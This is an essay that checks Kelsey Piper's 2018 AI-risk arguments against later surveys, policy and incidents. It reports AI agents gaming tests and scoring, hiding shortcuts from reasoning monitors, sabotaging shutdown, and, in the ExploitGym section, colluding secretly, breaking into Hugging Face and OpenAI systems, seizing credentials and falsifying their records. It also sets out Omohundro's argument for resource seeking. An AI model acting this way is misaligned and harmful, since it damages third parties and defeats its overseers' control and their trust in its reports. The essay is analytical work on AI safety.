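This claim is about research priorities, which the surveys asked about in almost the same words each time. In 2016, 49% of respondents wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more than it did. By 2023, the share was 70%. Respondents also rated Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. In 2016, 39% called this an important problem or one of the most important in the field, according to Slate Star Codex. In 2023, 54% chose one of the top two categories.

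In the 2023 survey, however, 55% of those asked thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of the research. Most also thought that Russell's problem was no more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. This may be because learning about the subject makes people worry, though people who already worry are also more likely to learn about it.

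The change was much more dramatic in public. In March 2023 an open letter called on laboratories to pause their largest experiments. Two months later, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real*, hundreds of prominent people signed a single sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". The sentence listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but did not mention climate change. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the signatories.

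Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed too. They and LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the work behind deep learning. Hinton left Google that month to speak freely about the dangers, and said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the three men's estimates of the chance of catastrophe as 10–20% for Hinton, 20% for Bengio and less than 0.01% for LeCun. They may define catastrophe somewhat differently, but that is unlikely to explain a thousandfold gap. They know the technology about equally well, so they must disagree about something else, such as how systems far more capable than today's will behave.

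Etzioni has changed his position less. He later argued that certain advances would give warning long before human-level AI, and that people would then have ample time to design reliable off-switches. He still rejects the alarm, but his argument implies that people will need to design those off-switches.

By September 2026, some of the AI companies' own staff were making the argument. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Coxon warned AI could end humanity by the end of the decade, and had first met the idea at school in *Superintelligence*, the Nick Bostrom book that Piper describes. A former colleague, Will DePue, called Coxon a "normal researcher". *An Anthropic researcher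 quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

In 2016 Etzioni and Russell argued about whether superintelligence was too far off to worry about, while Coxon disagreed with Anthropic about whether a company that takes the danger of superintelligence seriously should be building it. Piper's modest claim about common ground has held up. Agreement that the problem deserves research has grown, but people still disagree about how large the danger is and what to do about it.

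### Two changes of mind at Vox

In 2015, Piper's former colleague Matthews doubted the danger because mainstream computer scientists weren't issuing joint statements about it, as climate scientists do in their field. It seemed sensible to expect such statements if the danger were real, and he concluded that a small community had talked itself into a strange worry. Mainstream computer scientists issued a joint statement in 2023. Matthews says that mainstream institutions were worse at prediction than he had assumed, and that he now gives much more weight to the people who were worried early.

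His change of mind supports only part of Piper's article. He says that his error was dismissing the idea that AI could matter enormously, not failing to adopt anyone's particular estimate of the danger. The people he now trusts disagree about how great the danger is. He now works for the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which helped pay for the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

Piper has changed her emphasis more than her position. She opened the 2018 article by saying that advanced AI "could end all life on earth". In a later version, she says instead that it "could permanently cut off human civilization from a good future". The new wording is better because it covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control, and it no longer implies that AI would necessarily threaten all other life as well.

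Her later reporting dealt more with what AI companies were doing. In May 2024 she revealed in Vox that OpenAI had made departing employees promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. Her report was relevant to her 2018 worry about preparation because outsiders depend on insiders to tell them when a company is being careless.

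By the end of 2025, Piper's main complaint was that people predict AI badly. In *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress*, Piper (2025) argues that people who hate AI tend to assume it is incompetent or useless, while technology enthusiasts expect it to make everyone richer without much disruption. She wants readers to treat whether they like AI, whether it works and what it will do to the economy as separate questions. Her own sentence about "most experts" would have been better if it had also kept separate questions apart.

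### Fifty people and no policy

Piper cited an estimate that around 50 people worked full time on technical AI safety. That number depends heavily on who is counted. Making image classifiers harder to fool, for example, might count as safety work or as ordinary engineering, and Piper put that kind of work in a separate category. Nobody can now check the figure exactly, but the field was tiny even if the true number was twice as high.

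The field has grown a great deal since 2018. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety research and another 500 in work such as policy and governance. A full-time equivalent can be two people working half time, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with Piper's 50 people, but it suggests that technical research grew roughly twelvefold in seven years. It is still small compared with AI research as a whole. The organisers of the 2023 survey found contact details for about 20,000 researchers who had published at just six AI venues.

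Piper also quoted a 2018 review's statement that public policy on artificial general intelligence "does not exist", and added that the US government had no department for AI. Governments did have policies on AI in general. The Pentagon, for example, had opened a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center that June. But these policies were about using AI and competing in it, not about systems that might escape human control.

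Binding AI laws now exist, mostly outside US federal law. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It normally requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm and to report serious incidents. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which, according to Kaplan, excludes most of the Claude models released in 2026. Lawmakers based the thresholds on training compute because it is easy to measure, but it has become a poor guide to capability.

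US federal rules have been less durable. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress still has not passed a law written for such models. The main safety commitments companies have made to the White House, beginning with seven companies in July 2023, are voluntary.

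Most of the international arrangements are also voluntary. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish the level of risk at which they would stop developing or releasing a model. No court can enforce either document. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test advanced models, but did not give them the power to block a release.

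Piper's description of how little anyone was doing in 2018 is borne out. The United States still has no department for AI.

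## Checking the claims about how AI could become dangerous

How much the thin preparation matters depends on whether Piper was right about the danger itself. Her argument runs through her third and fifth answers and has five steps:

1. An AI system pursues the goal it learned in training.
2. That goal often differs from the one its makers intended.
3. A capable system will pursue it by routes that nobody expected.
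4. Almost any goal makes it useful to have more resources and to stay switched on.
5. More capable systems will therefore behave more adversarially.

### Cheating, from video games to 2026

Piper took her examples of specification gaming from a list compiled by Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind. In one, researchers wanted simulated creatures to learn to jump, and measured how far their feet rose above the ground. The creatures grew into tall poles and did flips. In another, a program playing the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* found a bug that made a key reappear, and used it to raise its score. Krakovna was collecting failures, so her list couldn't show how common they were. A sceptic in 2018 could also fairly have dismissed them as bugs in simple games and simulations.

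Testers can now measure how often AI agents cheat. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan chose the scenarios, so these are not rates for everyday work. But the highest rate was nearly 80 times the lowest on the same tests, so frequent cheating is not inevitable.

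Training can also teach a model to cheat, because reinforcement learning rewards any trick that the scoring misses. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and got full marks. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but the site offered no way to do this. It took administrator control of the machine, changed the time there and was also rewarded.

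Punishing such behaviour can backfire. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally exposed the model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. The model discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

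The verdict on the first three steps is "borne out". Piper's word "goal" is a little too simple, though, because the same model can behave very differently under different instructions. After the July incident described below, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks computers outside its task. The rate of these attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT's customers get.

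### Why almost any goal might be dangerous

The fourth step is Omohundro's. A chess program wants to win, so it will take a piece if that helps. For the same reason it would use more computers if it could get them, and stop someone from switching it off in the middle of a game. Suppose that a system always picks the action that does most for its goal, and let *U* measure how well an action serves that goal. If *A* is the set of actions open to it now, and *B* is a larger set that includes all of *A*, then

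max *U* over *B* ≥ max *U* over *A*

Extra options can't make the best available option worse. Money, computers and passwords all add options, and being switched off removes nearly all of them. This is true whatever goal an AI has, so Omohundro's argument covers harmless goals as well as sinister ones.

The argument that AI systems will seek resources has limits. Getting resources takes effort and may not be worth it, and a system has to plan far enough ahead to see the benefit. Developers can also train a system to leave other people's computers alone. Omohundro allowed for this, writing that these tendencies would appear "unless explicitly counteracted", but Piper left that condition out of her summary. Turner and colleagues proved a version of the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), but their theorem covers systems that choose perfectly, which trained neural networks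 don't do.

Piper's statement that AI systems "already do that", in the form of glitches in games, is not borne out as a description of 2018. The programs in her examples exploited faulty scores, but none of them acquired computing power or avoided being switched off.

Later experiments on whether AI models resist being switched off gave ambiguous results. In 2025 Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down partway through. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, even though it had been told to allow it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind then studied similar behaviour in other models and found that it disappeared once the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over the problems. Those models seem to have been trying to finish their work, which is less worrying than a drive to survive, but it is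 still worrying if shutdown works only when the instructions are carefully worded.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 something similar happened on a much larger scale, outside any staged experiment. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use one particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and meant to keep the agents offline and apart from one another. The set included 198 tasks that no model had solved, and some of those were probably impossible.

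Agents that were stuck found a way to leave one another messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Nearly all of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

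Within hours the agents could work out the hidden data for any task without using the flaw. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring system would check how they got the data. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the simple cheat would have worked. The agents spent days working on ways to fool the check they expected, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

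According to OpenAI, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, got hold of some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. Agents then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July and linked it to the attack the next day.

People still disagree about what the agents were after. OpenAI's report describes them as cheating by looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think it mattered more to them to learn how to trick the scoring, since many were already sure that their tasks had no solution. They had an AI model sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and an agent could count under several motives:

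| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords and other credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check this sorting in detail. They spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read the transcripts. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that nobody should call such a report independent. The objection is reasonable, but OpenAI had little to gain from the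 findings that stayed in. The uncertainty about motives matters more, because the fourth step of Piper's argument depends on them.

### Instrumental goals, or only persistence?

Leech and Fraser's *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (2026) interprets the 66 agents that wanted infrastructure or credentials as seeking power. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a similar account, in which some agents stopped working on their own tasks and pursued access and credentials that might be useful to the whole group. Omohundro's argument predicts this behavior, since hundreds of agents with different tasks could all use the same passwords. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the incident "exactly what has been predicted" in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*.

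The main model may instead have sought access out of habit, without working out that access helps with almost anything. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying that it trained the model "to be highly persistent and diligent in its work". Some of the model's training had also rewarded probing computers that were off limits. Habit probably explains a good deal of the behavior, but not all of it. Wijk and colleagues paraphrase one agent as reasoning that generic capabilities could be useful to its peers, which is a small example of Omohundro's argument.

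The agents put much less effort into survival. Several deliberately risked crashing their runs, or ended them early, so that others could learn how the scoring worked. One agreed to do this with a large budget left, reasoning that its chances were already close to nil: "Sacrifice rational." This doesn't fit Piper's flat statement that goal-driven systems will "work to preserve themselves", but it does fit Omohundro's argument, in which survival is only a means and a system with no hope of reaching its goal alone gains nothing by continuing.

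The fourth step is therefore partly borne out. Agents did seek resources because resources were useful for many purposes, but the evidence that agents seek to survive is weak.

The last step, from greater ability to more adversarial behaviour, is also "partly borne out". Cheating hasn't simply become more common as models have improved. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable models available, yet Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's tests and Fable 5.2 cheated in only a few runs. But capable agents can do far more damage when they do misbehave. The agents in July broke into another company, whereas the programs in Krakovna's list only invalidated a score.

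In her fifth answer, Piper also predicted that an AI would say whatever made people least likely to switch it off. The agents in July put great effort into deceiving the automatic scoring, and some learned to make their records show one command while they ran another. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to deceive people, but none of the agents told a human what was going on, and only three to six of the roughly 1,300 transcripts showed an agent considering it. Recent models often recognise that they may be in a test, which would let them behave better there than elsewhere, but this doesn't show that they choose their answers in order to stay switched on.

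### The case against alarm

Nothing like Piper's extinction scenario has happened. People send AI models billions of messages a day, and the models mostly do what they are asked. Even during the attack, some agents refused to take part. One wrote that what the others were doing was "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Another suggested emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, and a third vetoed the idea as social engineering, although the break-in was already under way.

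The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker set out the best-known objections in *Enlightenment Now* in February 2018, ten months before Piper's article. He argued that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with a desire for power, since being good at reaching goals doesn't give a system the goal of dominating anyone. He also found the disaster stories incoherent. In them, engineers are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and the machine can outwit everyone but can't understand a simple request.

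Omohundro's argument is an answer to the first objection because it requires only that an AI have goals that power would serve, not that it desire power. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had already answered the point about misunderstanding in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016). He agreed that a superintelligent machine would know what people meant, but said it might not care. He pointed out that people know evolution gave them a sex drive so that they would reproduce, but use contraception anyway.

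The July incident supports Alexander on this point. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway. One understood its instructions and told itself, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Pinker was right that engineers would test their systems, but in this case the harm began during a test.

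A related dispute concerns large language models, which turned out to understand human values much better than many people had expected. The researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that this should make people more optimistic. He said that writers at MIRI had treated it as very hard to specify human values in a form a machine could use, and that GPT-4 could already judge everyday actions about as sensibly as most people. Yudkowsky and others replied that the hard part had always been getting a machine to act on those values.

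Barnett's argument has some merit, because developers can now use a model's judgement to grade the behaviour of other models, which nobody could do in 2018. But it weakens Piper's article only slightly, because she had already distinguished understanding human values from holding them in her eighth answer, and the agents' behaviour in July showed how much the two can differ.

Her comparison of AI with a rocket that engineers must get right before launch has held up less well. Developers have released dozens of models, then found and repaired faults in them. OpenAI reports that it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen. Since July it has extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to tests like ExploitGym, and it is training models to stop and say so when a task is impossible.

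But repairs depend on someone noticing the fault and acting on it. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to similar activity, and they decided that the test could continue. The company didn't understand what was happening until almost eight weeks after the first sighting. It could stop the agents at that point, but Piper's rocket stands for a system that nobody could stop, so her comparison can't be tested yet.

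The most useful outside judgement of the present danger comes from METR, though it covers only one developer, Anthropic. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If METR is right, the low risk in July is weak evidence that the risk from much more capable models will also be low.

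### The internet and the least cautious actor

Piper expected people to connect AI systems to the internet despite the danger, and they have. OpenAI let ChatGPT browse the web in 2023, and the leading developers now sell agents that use websites for their customers. She was also right that people would do this because systems need the internet to make money for their creators.

Piper was less right in expecting cautious developers to protect themselves by "keeping their AI off the internet". OpenAI tried this with the ExploitGym agents, but the agents got online within about a day.

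Her other political claim was that "we're at the mercy of the least cautious actor". The main incident so far happened at OpenAI, one of the world's leading laboratories, rather than at a reckless startup or a secretive government. OpenAI had security staff, a sealed test environment and a good deal of monitoring, though not on that test. Anthropic may have had a similar incident, since Defense One (2026) refers to breakouts in July involving both companies. Part of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

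OpenAI expects many other models, including ones that anybody can download, to reach similar abilities soon. Some of the people who run them will take fewer precautions than OpenAI did, and the mostly voluntary rules described earlier won't stop them. But Piper was writing about an AI that could copy itself beyond anyone's reach. No developer's carelessness has yet put everyone in danger in that way, so the verdict on this claim is "not yet testable".
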